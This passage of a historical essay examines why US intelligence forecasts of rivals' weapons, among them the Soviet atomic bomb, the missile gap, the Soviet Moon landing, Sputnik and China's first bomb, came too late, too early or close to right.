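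Lowenhaupt blames "hubris". Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, may not have been used to information from secret sources. This explanation does not fit Lowenhaupt's account very well, because the analysts spent years pursuing the calcium through informants, intercepted letters and shipping records. They evidently believed their sources about the calcium but trusted the geology more. Willard Machle reached much the same conclusion in his complaint to Hillenkoetter after the test. He used "conventional intelligence" to mean estimates of Soviet uranium based entirely on geological reasoning.

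The purity requirements for calcium also held a clue to when the first reactor started. The Soviets sent Bitterfeld requirements based only on theory in November 1946, then more realistic ones in February 1947. The analysts guessed that the Soviets had been experimenting with a partial mock-up, but a real reactor had started between those dates.

The analysts should also have inferred the type of reactor from the purity requirements. Reactors that use graphite need purer uranium than those that use heavy water, and the Soviets were asking for the purer uranium. The analysts drew no conclusion, Lowenhaupt thinks, because the Americans had used the same very pure uranium in both types. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

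Taking the Bitterfeld calcium evidence at face value would have brought analysts closer to the correct date, but it would also have led them to overestimate the size of the project. The first Soviet production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, a fifth of what they had inferred from the calcium.

Uranium reserves were in any case a poor guide to when the Soviets would have their first bomb. The analysts expected a ton of uranium to yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. At that rate, the roughly six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb would require 15 to 30 tons of uranium. The Soviets would also need uranium to fill a reactor, but the analysts estimated that loading two large reactors would take only about 200 tons. They believed that in 1947 the Soviets already had oxide containing about twice that much uranium.

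Reserves in the ground mattered much more for the size of a later stockpile. In a State Department note of July 1949, R. Gordon Arneson used them to forecast the 1957 stockpile, basing his figure on 2,500 tons of uranium metal.

Gordin does count the uranium shortage among the things that most slowed the Soviets, along with their run-down industry and the needs of the civilian economy. With better ore they might have tested a bomb even sooner. But the analysts overestimated the shortage's effect, and their method made that likely. Forecasts that treat known reserves as the maximum tend to be too late, because further prospecting usually finds more.

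### What Stalin could force

Groves concluded that the Soviet economy could not support an atomic project under normal conditions. Gordin argues that Stalin made conditions abnormal, because he could deprive the civilian economy of resources, keep a large army mobilized, search Central Asia for uranium and strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe without facing unrest at home. On this account, the physicists who gave shorter forecasts were partly lucky. They had judged the physics, which was manageable, but the industrial obstacles that worried Groves were real, and Stalin overcame them by force.

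Many forecasters saw that the Soviets could concentrate their resources on the bomb. Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, wrote in November 1947 that they could do so only by dangerously neglecting other major projects, and he treated this as a reason to doubt that they would have a bomb soon. Vannevar Bush conceded in a 1949 book that a dictatorship "can order effort, no matter how much it hurts", but still thought the Americans had more time than they had believed in 1945.

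Groves's forecast of September 1945 shows roughly how much the assumption about pace mattered. Expecting a peacetime pace instead of a major effort added two to five years to his estimate for the industrial work. The CIA's 1948 allowance for delay falls within that range.

Misjudging how hard a rival will work can make a forecast too late or too early. It made the Soviet forecasts too late because Stalin gave the bomb the highest priority. A forecaster who expects an all-out effort from a rival that never makes one will predict too early a date.

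### Scattered responsibility

Houghton puts most of the blame on organization. During the war, Groves controlled all American intelligence on the German atomic project, and his staff established that Germany would not have a bomb in time to use it. After the war, the government dismantled this system and divided its work among several agencies. The CIA did not set up an Office of Scientific Intelligence until January 1949, eight months before the Soviet test. Houghton also describes a vicious circle in which reassuring estimates removed the pressure to improve the intelligence behind them.

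Some evidence supports this. Steury notes that about nine months before the test, a government review criticized ORE for poor coordination in scientific intelligence. ORE also seems to have paid little attention to the Soviet bomb, since none of its roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 dealt only with it.

The three scholars who reviewed *The Nuclear Spies* for the roundtable nevertheless rejected its main argument. Timothy McDonnell thinks access explains more than organization. The Americans became confident about Germany only after they had invaded it and could question its scientists and read their papers. They had no such access to the Soviet Union, where the government built its nuclear cities deep in the forests and left them off maps, according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game*.

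Nancy Gallagher argues that tighter central control might have made the estimates worse. Groves and others who wanted to keep the American monopoly had shut out the scientists who favored international control of atomic energy, who were often the same ones warning that the Soviets would soon have a bomb. Joshua Rovner adds that centralization could have helped only if someone in the government had better estimates. He sees no sign of any in Houghton's evidence, so a stronger central authority would probably have made officials more confident in the wrong estimate.

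The Bitterfeld episode supports the reviewers. Groves's atomic intelligence section moved as a unit to the CIA's predecessor in early 1947. The section held both the calcium reports and the uranium figures, so it did not need another agency to provide the missing information.

Poor access and scattered responsibility mostly widen the error, because they leave analysts with less evidence and more reliant on their existing beliefs. During the war, Groves's staff admired German science, and when they found little sign of a German bomb, they suspected the Germans were keeping the work secret. Most officials had no such respect for Soviet science, and the lack of news from the Soviet Union did not worry them in the same way.

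### Low regard for Soviet science

Houghton collects many examples of American contempt for Soviet science and industry. One joke was that the Soviets could not smuggle an atomic bomb into the United States in a suitcase because they had not yet perfected the suitcase. An executive at DuPont, which had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, told Groves that Soviet workers let machinery "pound itself to death". Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that if his forecast of 15 to 20 years was wrong, the true figure might be 40 to 50.

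Others made the more serious argument that dictatorship held back science. Bush believed that science needed free discussion, and that German physicists had failed to build a bomb partly because military men who knew nothing of the subject were in charge. The Soviet Union seemed to have the same weakness, since the botanist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded its leaders to reject genetics. But the damage to biology was a poor guide to physics, in which the Soviet Union had many capable researchers. Kurchatov, for instance, had built Europe's first cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, in 1934.

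American scientists who had known Soviet physicists before the war were much less dismissive, and some of their forecasts were slightly too early. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck estimated that the Soviets would need three or four years at most. In November the chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate it would take them three years, and early in 1946 the chemist Harrison Brown warned that the American monopoly might end within three years. The least accurate of these forecasts was about 14 months too early, a far smaller error than Groves's. Respect for their Soviet colleagues may not fully explain the scientists' short forecasts, because many of them wanted international control of the bomb and so had a motive to stress the urgency.

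Contempt for Soviet scientists explains the errors of Groves and Truman better than those of the CIA. The agency's surviving estimates focus on uranium and equipment, and its director, Hillenkoetter, warned Congress after the test against assuming that Russian scientists "are dumb or something". Where contempt did influence a forecast, it pushed the predicted date later and made the mistake hard to correct. When intelligence officers reported the Soviet explosion, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson at first preferred to believe that a reactor had blown up.

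### Five years until what?

Gordin also blames what he calls the problem of specification. Forecasters seldom said whether having a bomb meant knowing how to make one, running a reactor, producing the material, testing a device, building up a stockpile or being able to strike the United States. People could honestly keep repeating "five years" because they could mean a different event each time. Their agreement also looked more impressive than it was, because listeners did not notice that the many well-informed people giving the same number had different and sometimes conflicting reasons.

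In his book, for example, Bush reassured readers that it might be quite a few years before two countries faced each other "over great piles of atomic bombs". This was defensible as a forecast of large stockpiles, but a reader in 1949 could easily have taken it to mean that the first Soviet bomb was years away.

Gordin notices the same five-year gap even in the CIA's 1948 forecast, which did specify its milestone. Its two dates were mid-1950, about five years after the first American bomb, and mid-1953, five years after the forecast.

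Repeating the same number of years as time passes pushes the predicted date later. "Five years" would have been exactly right in August 1944, but anyone still saying it on the eve of the Soviet test was wrong by five years. A vague milestone widens the error without consistently making the forecast late, since the listener may have in mind either an earlier or a later event than the speaker.

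## The view that forecasters expect rivals too early: the missile gap, the German bomb and the Moon

The opposite view is that forecasters overestimate rivals because analysts are blamed when an enemy weapon appears without warning, while few people complain when a predicted weapon never appears. Military services also have a reason to exaggerate, since a stronger enemy helps them ask for more money. Garthoff describes this tendency to assume the worst in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of *Watching the Bear*, and finds that such interests influenced the armed services' intelligence staffs more than they influenced the CIA.

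The missile gap is the best evidence for this view. In December 1957 US intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but by then it had only four.

### From bombers to missiles

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of this "bomber gap". At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range Soviet bomber. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many and would soon open a second factory. By 1956 the national estimate was that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34,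 but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. The Soviets never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 that served as tankers.

Kaplan argues that the number 500 originally referred to bombers. American studies had suggested that the Soviets would need about that many to hit the targets they supposedly wanted to destroy. When the bombers did not appear, the Air Force applied the number to ICBMs. This is consistent with *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, 1957), which defined a first capability as 10 prototype ICBMs and a "substantial" one as 500, and called both numbers arbitrary.

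The analysts expected the first 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 missiles two or at most three years after the first 10. In August 1958 the CIA moved the date for the first 10 to 1959, which put 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. By then the Soviets had fired four to six ICBMs over the full test range, and the analysts admitted that they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missiles.

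These forecasts were years too early. The Soviet Union still had fewer than 100 ICBM launchers in mid-1963, and it did not reach 500 until at least 1966. According to Garthoff, the estimates made from 1954 to early 1957 had put the first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Analysts brought the date forward after the first Soviet ICBM flight and Sputnik, in what he calls a "somewhat panicked reaction".

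In February 1960 the agencies issued a new estimate that counted only missiles on launchers, since a missile in a warehouse is not an immediate threat. The table compares that estimate with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had, according to Bird and Bird.

| Date | Estimate of February 1960 | Air Force figure | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
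| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that their estimate gave three separate forecasts for mid-1963. The Air Force expected 700 ICBMs, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Even the lowest forecast was more than twice the actual number.

Better evidence ended the argument over the missile gap in 1961. In August 1960, the first successful Corona spy satellite had photographed more of the Soviet Union than all previous U-2 spy plane flights combined. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and had hardly any ICBMs. That September the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high. By then the United States was well ahead, having put its first ICBM unit into service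 in 1959.

### Budgets and blame

The Air Force wanted a large missile force of its own, and its estimates were consistently the highest. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington in 1958 that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. The CIA investigated and found nothing to support the charge. Lanphier's sources may have counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

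The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest estimates of Soviet missile strength, and these were also the most accurate. So budget interests do not always make a rival look stronger. But the low estimates did not necessarily come from better analysis. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence doubted for years that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb, because he could not believe they were capable of it. The same low opinion of Soviet science that led some forecasters to expect the Soviet bomb too late would have made his missile forecasts more accurate.

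Politicians also criticized analysts for lowering their estimates. In January 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, had to defend the lower missile estimates at a hostile Senate hearing. Its chairman, Lyndon Johnson, asked why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". The senators suspected that the new forecast for mid-1961 was too low, but it was at least 35 times too high.

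### What a rival could build and what it will build

Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, had told Congress a week earlier that the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Dulles replied that this was only part of the reason, and that the agencies also had more evidence about Soviet plans.

A forecast of what a rival could build assumes that it uses its factories fully and makes the weapon a priority. It is an upper limit, much like an earliest possible date. A forecast of what the rival will build must also allow for the cost, the rival's other priorities, and the chance that it will wait for a better design. The 1958 figures of 100 and 500 missiles were of the first kind, and the analysts said in footnotes that they measured Soviet capacity, not probable stockpiles. But officials and politicians often treated them as predictions. In 1959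 Gates's predecessor, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority", which was easy to mistake for a prediction.

The Soviets chose to wait for a better missile. Their first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds (230 metric tons) and needed enormous support facilities. Its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so it was hard to keep ready to fire. The Soviets deployed only a handful and developed a smaller missile, the SS-7, which could store its fuel on board.

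Analysts had some evidence of this before 1961, but they disagreed about what it meant. A panel of missile experts advising the CIA had expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash program. The CIA, Army and Navy attributed a long pause in testing to unsolved problems, while the Air Force thought it meant the missile was ready.

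Nobody could find the missiles either. By April 1960 the agencies had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that building a force of the predicted size might take as many as 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them. The Air Force replied that the searchers were missing evidence. Some officers at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, said the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries. The U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so nobody could rule this out, and the lack of evidence did little to lower the forecasts.

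Garthoff disputes the view that these mistakes were reasonable for the sake of safety because overestimating a rival leads only to some unnecessary precautions. He argues that Soviet plans depended partly on American ones. An American buildup based on an exaggerated threat could therefore lead the Soviets to build more as well, so a forecast that was too early could help produce the force it had predicted.

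### The German bomb

Germany was the first rival Americans feared would build an atomic bomb, but it never built one. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that powerful uranium bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. Four years later Hans Bethe and Edward Teller warned Oppenheimer that the Germans might have enough material for a number of bombs by the end of 1943.

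The German army had given up on a bomb in early 1942, after concluding that it would come too late to affect the war. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and learned from them how far behind the Germans were. Germany surrendered without having built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, something the Americans had done in December 1942.

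Bethe expected a German bomb too early and, in his 1946 article with Frederick Seitz, a Soviet bomb about two years too late, so the same person can make both mistakes. Opinions of the rival's scientists probably explain part of the difference, since most American physicists thought very highly of their German colleagues, and some had studied under them. The stakes also differed, because Bethe and Teller were writing during a war, after reports of a powerful new German weapon, and they thought there was a considerable probability that it used uranium. The German case is weaker evidence of bias than the missile gap, where the agencies issued numerical estimates for several years and kept them high as contrary evidence accumulated.

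### The Soviet Moon landing

The Soviet Union tried to land a person on the Moon but never succeeded. US analysts forecast the date of a Soviet landing at least five times before Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

| Date of forecast | Earliest possible landing | Most probable landing |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | After 1965 | Not given |
| April 1961 | About 1969 | Not given |
| September 1965 | About mid-1969 | Not given |
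| March 1967 | Mid- to late 1969 | 1970 or 1971 |
| June 1969 | Late 1971 | 1972 or later |

The early forecasts were guesses about a program that did not yet exist. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs* explains that analysts in April 1961 assumed the Soviets were planning a landing because it was the obvious next goal. In April 1963 Sherman Kent, who headed the board that approved national estimates, conceded that there was no evidence of a Soviet program, but he still put the odds at better than even that the Soviets would try to land before the Americans or in close competition with them.

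Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst, wrote a report in the summer of 1963 finding no evidence of a Soviet program to land on the Moon, and another in 1964 suggesting that a huge new launch site was for a space station. The CIA published neither. Stevens suspected that a senior official, Albert Wheelon, had blocked them to protect NASA, whose head was telling people that the Soviets were racing to the Moon. Wheelon did not remember intervening and said that he would have wanted to be sure before issuing an estimate that could affect national policy.

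Stevens was probably right when he wrote the first report. In July 1963 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences told a British astronomer that the country had rejected a crewed landing for the time being. The Soviets did not decide to attempt one until August 1964, according to *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967*, Astronautix's annotated copy of that estimate. They had originally approved the N1, the giant rocket for the new site, to launch a large space station. But Stevens acknowledged that the evidence was too thin for a firm conclusion, so Wheelon's caution was also defensible.

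Once the Soviets had a program, the forecasts improved. In September 1965 Kent wrote that the Soviets were probably not competing on Apollo's schedule, according to *Inconstant Moon* in The Space Review. A month later a panel of experts judged that if the Soviets were trying to reach the Moon, they were between 0 and 18 months behind. The March 1967 estimate gave 1970 or 1971 as the most likely date for a Soviet landing. This was later than the Soviet government's own plan, which allowed for a landing as early as the third quarter of 1969, but it was still too early.

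The N1 rocket was the main reason the Soviets never landed on the Moon. It failed on its first flight in early 1969 and on three more before the Soviets canceled it. US analysts seem to have missed the first failure, since the CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* reported in June 1969 that flight tests had not yet begun. The analysts still believed the Soviets would attempt a landing, but expected them to drop a simpler flight around the Moon because Apollo's success had removed the main reason for it.

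All the earliest possible dates in the table were correct, since no Soviet landing came before them. The most probable dates were wrong, but from 1965 the analysts were right that the Soviets were unlikely to beat Apollo, which was the question NASA cared about most. The forecasts shared a weakness with those for the German bomb. Giving a most probable date implies that the rival will eventually succeed, so a forecaster who thinks it may give up or fail needs to state the chance of that separately.

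### Wohlstetter's reply

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, challenged the belief that the United States always overestimated the Soviet Union. In two articles in *Foreign Policy*, he compared actual Soviet missile and bomber deployments with the forecasts that secretaries of defense had given Congress since the early 1960s. Most of the forecasts were too low, and the actual number was often above even the top of the predicted range.

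Wohlstetter's own influential 1959 article on the vulnerability of American bombers relied on the high missile estimates, according to Kaplan. RAND analysts thought they were being careful when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 ICBMs. They did not know that some agencies expected 50, because after 1958 the CIA stopped sending its national estimates to outside contractors.

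Garthoff reviewed the national estimates themselves and found the same pattern as Wohlstetter. The table gives some forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers from those estimates.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500 to 800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500 to 1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
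| October 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The estimates were accurate for the current year and the next year or two, because analysts could count launchers and see new ones under construction in satellite images. Longer-range estimates went wrong because the images could not show how many missiles Soviet leaders eventually wanted, and analysts assumed the leaders would be satisfied with enough to deter an attack. In 1964 the agencies said they did not believe the Soviets would try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers, and they repeated this for four years. The Soviets passed the United States in ICBMs in 1969 and in the combined total in 1973.

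Wohlstetter's comparison begins after the missile gap, so it leaves out the worst overestimates. Its result also depends on which weapons one counts. In the late 1960s the agencies thought the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 anti-missile launchers, but a 1972 treaty and its 1974 protocol limited them to 100. And some forecasts may have been reasonable when the analysts made them. An analyst writing in 1963 could hardly have known that Khrushchev would fall from power in October 1964 and that his successors would give the military more resources.

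Garthoff is more critical of the analysts. He finds it hard to understand why they did not expect the Soviets to want parity, given that the United States had decided it needed more than 1,000 ICBMs for deterrence.

### Had the forecasters overcorrected?

The forecasts went from far too high to far too low, which suggests that the agencies overcorrected after the embarrassment of 1961. The timing only partly fits, because the main estimates of September 1961 and July 1962 were still too high, and the long-range forecasts did not become clearly too low until 1963. But a separate estimate in November 1961, two months after the missile gap ended, had already forecast "several hundred" ICBMs for 1964 to 1967. The Soviets had nearly 700 by mid-1967.

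The Air Force's figures are harder to explain as overcorrection, because it had never accepted the lower estimates of 1961. In 1964 it forecast only 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, well below the actual 1,371. It still wanted money for missiles, so its budget interests cannot explain why its forecasts went from too high to too low.

The agencies had also greatly underestimated some Soviet forces during the missile gap itself. In February 1960, while predicting far too many ICBMs, they expected the Soviets to stop at about 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe and Asia but not the United States. The Soviets built 709. Garthoff blames this on analysts who assumed that Soviet planners shared the American preoccupation with intercontinental weapons. Europe and Asia mattered at least as much to Soviet leaders, because American and allied nuclear forces were stationed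 nearby.

Mistaken views of Soviet aims therefore explain more of the forecasting errors than a general tendency to exaggerate does. Before 1961 most analysts thought the Soviets wanted enough ICBMs to threaten American bomber bases, and they forecast too many. After 1963 they forecast too few, thinking the Soviets would settle for a modest deterrent. In both periods they knew much less about Soviet intentions than about Soviet missiles.

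The case for overcorrection is stronger in 1976. Critics who thought the estimators had become complacent persuaded the CIA to give its secret evidence to an outside panel, known as Team B. The panel predicted that the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It also expected a mobile system for shooting down missiles, which the Soviets never deployed, and it saw no sign that the weak Soviet economy was holding back the country's nuclear forces. But Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending, and did not speed it up again for nine years.

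## The view that forecasts are sound when there is evidence: Sputnik and the Chinese bomb

If forecasters err in both directions because they lack evidence, they should do well when they have some. The best-known example is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. US analysts had expected a Soviet satellite at about that time, although many people remember it as a second surprise like the Soviet atomic bomb. Their forecasts of China's first atomic bomb were mixed. In 1963 they came close to the right date, but seven weeks before the test of 16 October 1964 they concluded that it would probably not happen that year.

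### The satellite forecasts

In the summer of 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union both announced that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Analysts therefore knew that the Soviets intended to launch a satellite and roughly when.

In December 1955, the US intelligence agencies estimated in NIE 11-12-55 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite with few instruments by 1958. A month later, the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence told the Defense Department that the Soviets could do it in late 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no cost or effort. In NIE 11-5-57, which the CIA issued on 12 March 1957, the agencies wrote that the Soviets could orbit a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

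If "by 1958" meant the start of that year, the first forecast's date was three months too late. The January 1956 forecast dates were correct as earliest possible dates, since the launch came at least six months after them. The March 1957 forecast was also correct, but it concerned what the Soviets were able to do. In a May 1958 review, the CIA conceded that it had never predicted that they would actually launch in 1957.

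The analysts found it harder to name a month. In April 1957 they saw signs that the Soviets were preparing to launch something, but could not tell whether it was a satellite or an ICBM. According to the CIA's introduction to its Sputnik documents, the Office of Scientific Intelligence reported in June that a satellite launch was imminent. Yet on 5 July Allen Dulles wrote that the office lacked enough evidence to say when a launch was probable.

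Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, later recalled that by May her unit knew Sputnik would be launched between 20 September and 4 October. She said the colonel who could have issued a warning refused because he did not believe anything the Soviets said in public. The known documents support only part of this story. The earliest known report that gives a month dates from July, when a Soviet scientist told a colleague that the launch would come in September or October.

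### Vanguard and the public shock

Ordinary Americans had not read the estimates, and few had paid attention to Soviet announcements. On the day of the launch, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about a Soviet scientist's talk on rockets that did not mention a satellite. Most members of Congress knew little more. In January 1958 the CIA found that it had given two committees eight briefings on Soviet missiles in the previous two years, but had no record that anyone had mentioned the satellite estimate. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired one of the committees, nevertheless said that the agency had kept senior members fully informed.

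The rocket frightened people most, because one that could orbit a satellite might also carry a warhead to the United States. Eisenhower was calmer, partly because U-2 photographs had convinced him that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. He kept the photographs secret, so his reassurances sounded unconvincing.

The Soviets were first partly because Eisenhower had not tried to beat them. In the fall of 1955 his administration chose the Navy's Vanguard, which still had two stages in development, over an Army proposal that used the existing Redstone rocket. Vanguard was expected to carry better instruments but would not be ready before 1958, a year later than the Army's satellite. The administration chose it because it wanted a scientific project that would neither expose military rockets nor delay them. Eisenhower also hoped that a peaceful satellite would establish the right to fly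 over other countries in space, which later reconnaissance satellites would need.

CIA officials had urged the United States to move faster. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an assistant to the director, judged the United States and the Soviet Union about equally able to launch a satellite and recommended that the United States go first for the prestige. Herbert Scoville, who ran the agency's scientific intelligence, repeated the warning in April 1956. After Sputnik, Eisenhower admitted that an American satellite could already have been in orbit if the project had been combined with military programs. The Army launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, and Vanguard did not succeed until March.

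The four-month American lag is therefore weak evidence of which country had the better engineers. It also shows that forecasting who will be first requires knowing the leader's plans as well as the rival's. The CIA judged the Soviet side well, but the president did not think losing the race would matter much.

### The first Soviet ICBM

In the March 1957 estimate, analysts also forecast the first Soviet ICBM, though they admitted that they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were developing one. They estimated that the first unit could have prototype missiles ready for use in 1960 or 1961. Nine days later, the agencies reviewed their own work in *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-5-57* (1957) and noted an "almost total lack of firm evidence" on the subject.

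The Soviets successfully tested an ICBM on 21 August 1957, five months after the estimate. When a congressional subcommittee asked for a briefing, the CIA's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny the Soviet announcement of the test. The test did not contradict the estimate, which predicted when a trained unit would have a missile. The Soviets had four launchers by mid-1960, so the forecast was about right.

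The analysts had estimated the date by asking what missiles the Soviets would want, what their engineers could build and what their factories could produce. They assumed that the work would advance in logical steps, from a missile with a range of 700 nautical miles in 1956 to one of 1,600 in 1959 and then the ICBM. Their date was good, but they were wrong about the missile, which they expected to weigh about 300,000 pounds (136 metric tons). The SS-6 was far heavier. They also expected the Soviets' work on the satellite to help them develop the ICBM, but the Soviets built the ICBM first and used it to launch the satellite.

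The analysts then reacted to the ICBM flight and Sputnik by moving their forecast date too early, so better evidence made the forecast worse. The flights showed that the missile worked, but not whether the Soviets wanted to deploy it in that form.

### The Chinese bomb, 1962 to 1963

China began its nuclear program in the 1950s with Soviet help, which largely stopped when the Soviets withdrew their technicians in mid-1960. US analysts did not know how much help China had received before then.

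The CIA's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (NIE 13-2-62, 1962) estimated the earliest date for a Chinese nuclear test step by step. The Chinese had been building a plant to make uranium metal. If it was finished by the end of 1960 and produced 30 tons a month, the rate the analysts attributed to the early Soviet program, it could have made enough metal to fill a reactor by about September 1961. The reactor could then reach full power early in 1962 and yield enough plutonium for a test a year later, in early 1963.

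But the analysts had not found a reactor, and they doubted that the Chinese could keep to such a schedule. They expected the test after 1963, perhaps several years later. The Air Force expected it by 1963. The head of naval intelligence thought there was too little evidence for any reliable estimate.

According to Burr's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014), the agencies drafted another estimate in December 1962 but never completed it because they wanted more evidence. They got it in the spring of 1963, when aerial photographs revealed a small reactor at Baotou in Inner Mongolia. The agencies first used this evidence in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a survey of possible new nuclear powers dated 28 June 1963. The CIA released a fuller version of the survey in February 2026.

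The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), or SNIE 13-2-63, explained the reasoning four weeks later. The Baotou reactor could not have started before early 1962. The fuel would need a year in the reactor, and cooling it, extracting the plutonium and making a device would take another 9 to 12 months. The earliest possible test was therefore in early 1964, and a normal number of difficulties would delay it to late 1964 or 1965.

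| Date of estimate | Earliest possible test | More likely date |
|---|---|---|
| April 1962 | Early 1963 | After 1963, perhaps by several years |
| December 1962 (draft) | 1963 | Some years later |
| June 1963 | Early 1964 | Late 1964 or beyond |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 | Late 1964 or 1965 |
| August 1964 | Mid-1965, if Baotou was the only source of plutonium | After the end of 1964 |

The two forecasts of 1963 were very good. China tested its bomb in October 1964, at the start of the period that the analysts thought most likely. The photographs of Baotou had allowed them to reduce their uncertainty from several years to about one. Richard Ewing, a State Department intelligence officer, noted at the time that most of the agencies' representatives privately expected slower progress than the July estimate implied, so the published forecast was more accurate than many of their own opinions.

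### A test site without a bomb

In August 1964, satellite photographs showed that China was finishing a nuclear test site at Lop Nur, in the western desert. The site had a 325-foot (99-meter) tower at the center of a large circle, with bunkers and places for instruments. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (SNIE 13-4-64), issued on 26 August, concluded that the site could be ready in about two months, which was almost exactly right.

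But the analysts did not think that China would have a bomb to test there. Newer photographs suggested that the Baotou reactor had started in late 1963 at the earliest, and more probably in early 1964. They now allowed at least 18 months from the reactor's start to a finished device, so they did not expect enough plutonium before mid-1965. China could have had a second reactor, but photographs of about half of the suitable places had not shown one. On balance, the analysts expected the test after the end of 1964, though they did not rule out an earlier one.

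The analysts saw the problem with this conclusion and called it "incongruous" to prepare a test site without having a device nearly ready. They offered two explanations: Chinese weapons projects often advanced unevenly, and engineers might have started early at such a remote site to avoid a last-minute delay. Both were reasonable, but neither was evidence that the device was not nearly ready.

The analysts had made a similar choice over the Bitterfeld calcium in 1947. In both cases the rival was acting as if it had enough bomb material or soon would. The analysts instead trusted their own calculation of its supplies, which suggested otherwise, even though the rival knew its supplies better than they did.

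Air Force analysis of the fallout showed that the Chinese bomb's explosive was uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, rather than plutonium from Baotou. Burr reports that this startled the analysts, who had expected China to begin with plutonium as other nuclear powers had.

The analysts had known for years about the gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou that made the uranium. In July 1963 they thought its main building was less than half the size needed to produce weapon-grade uranium, and photographs showed only two of a probable 38 transformers in place. They concluded that Lanzhou could not produce such uranium before 1966, and more probably not until 1968 or 1969. According to Burr, it had begun to do so by late 1963, so their most probable date was at least four years too late. That error was slightly larger than the famous one over the Soviet bomb, but few people noticed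 it because the forecast for the Chinese bomb itself was nearly right.

Even after the test, the analysts found the plant's success hard to accept. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965) suggested that Lanzhou had only partly enriched the uranium and that the Chinese had finished enriching it by another method.

Other officials had been more willing to expect a test soon. In September 1964 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that most of the evidence still pointed to a date after 1964. Secretary of State Dean Rusk nevertheless announced on 29 September that an explosion might come soon and that the United States had prepared for it. The announcement may have helped prevent another shock like Sputnik. The test came 17 days later, and Burr finds no panic in East Asia except in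 Taiwan.

### China's hydrogen bomb and missiles

China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, two years and eight months after its first atomic bomb. The United States had taken more than seven years. In April 1962 the agencies did not believe that China could have thermonuclear weapons by the end of the decade, but the Air Force thought, correctly, that China could test a heavy device by then. In February 1965 the agencies still thought a deliverable hydrogen bomb unlikely for "several years", which is too vague to score.

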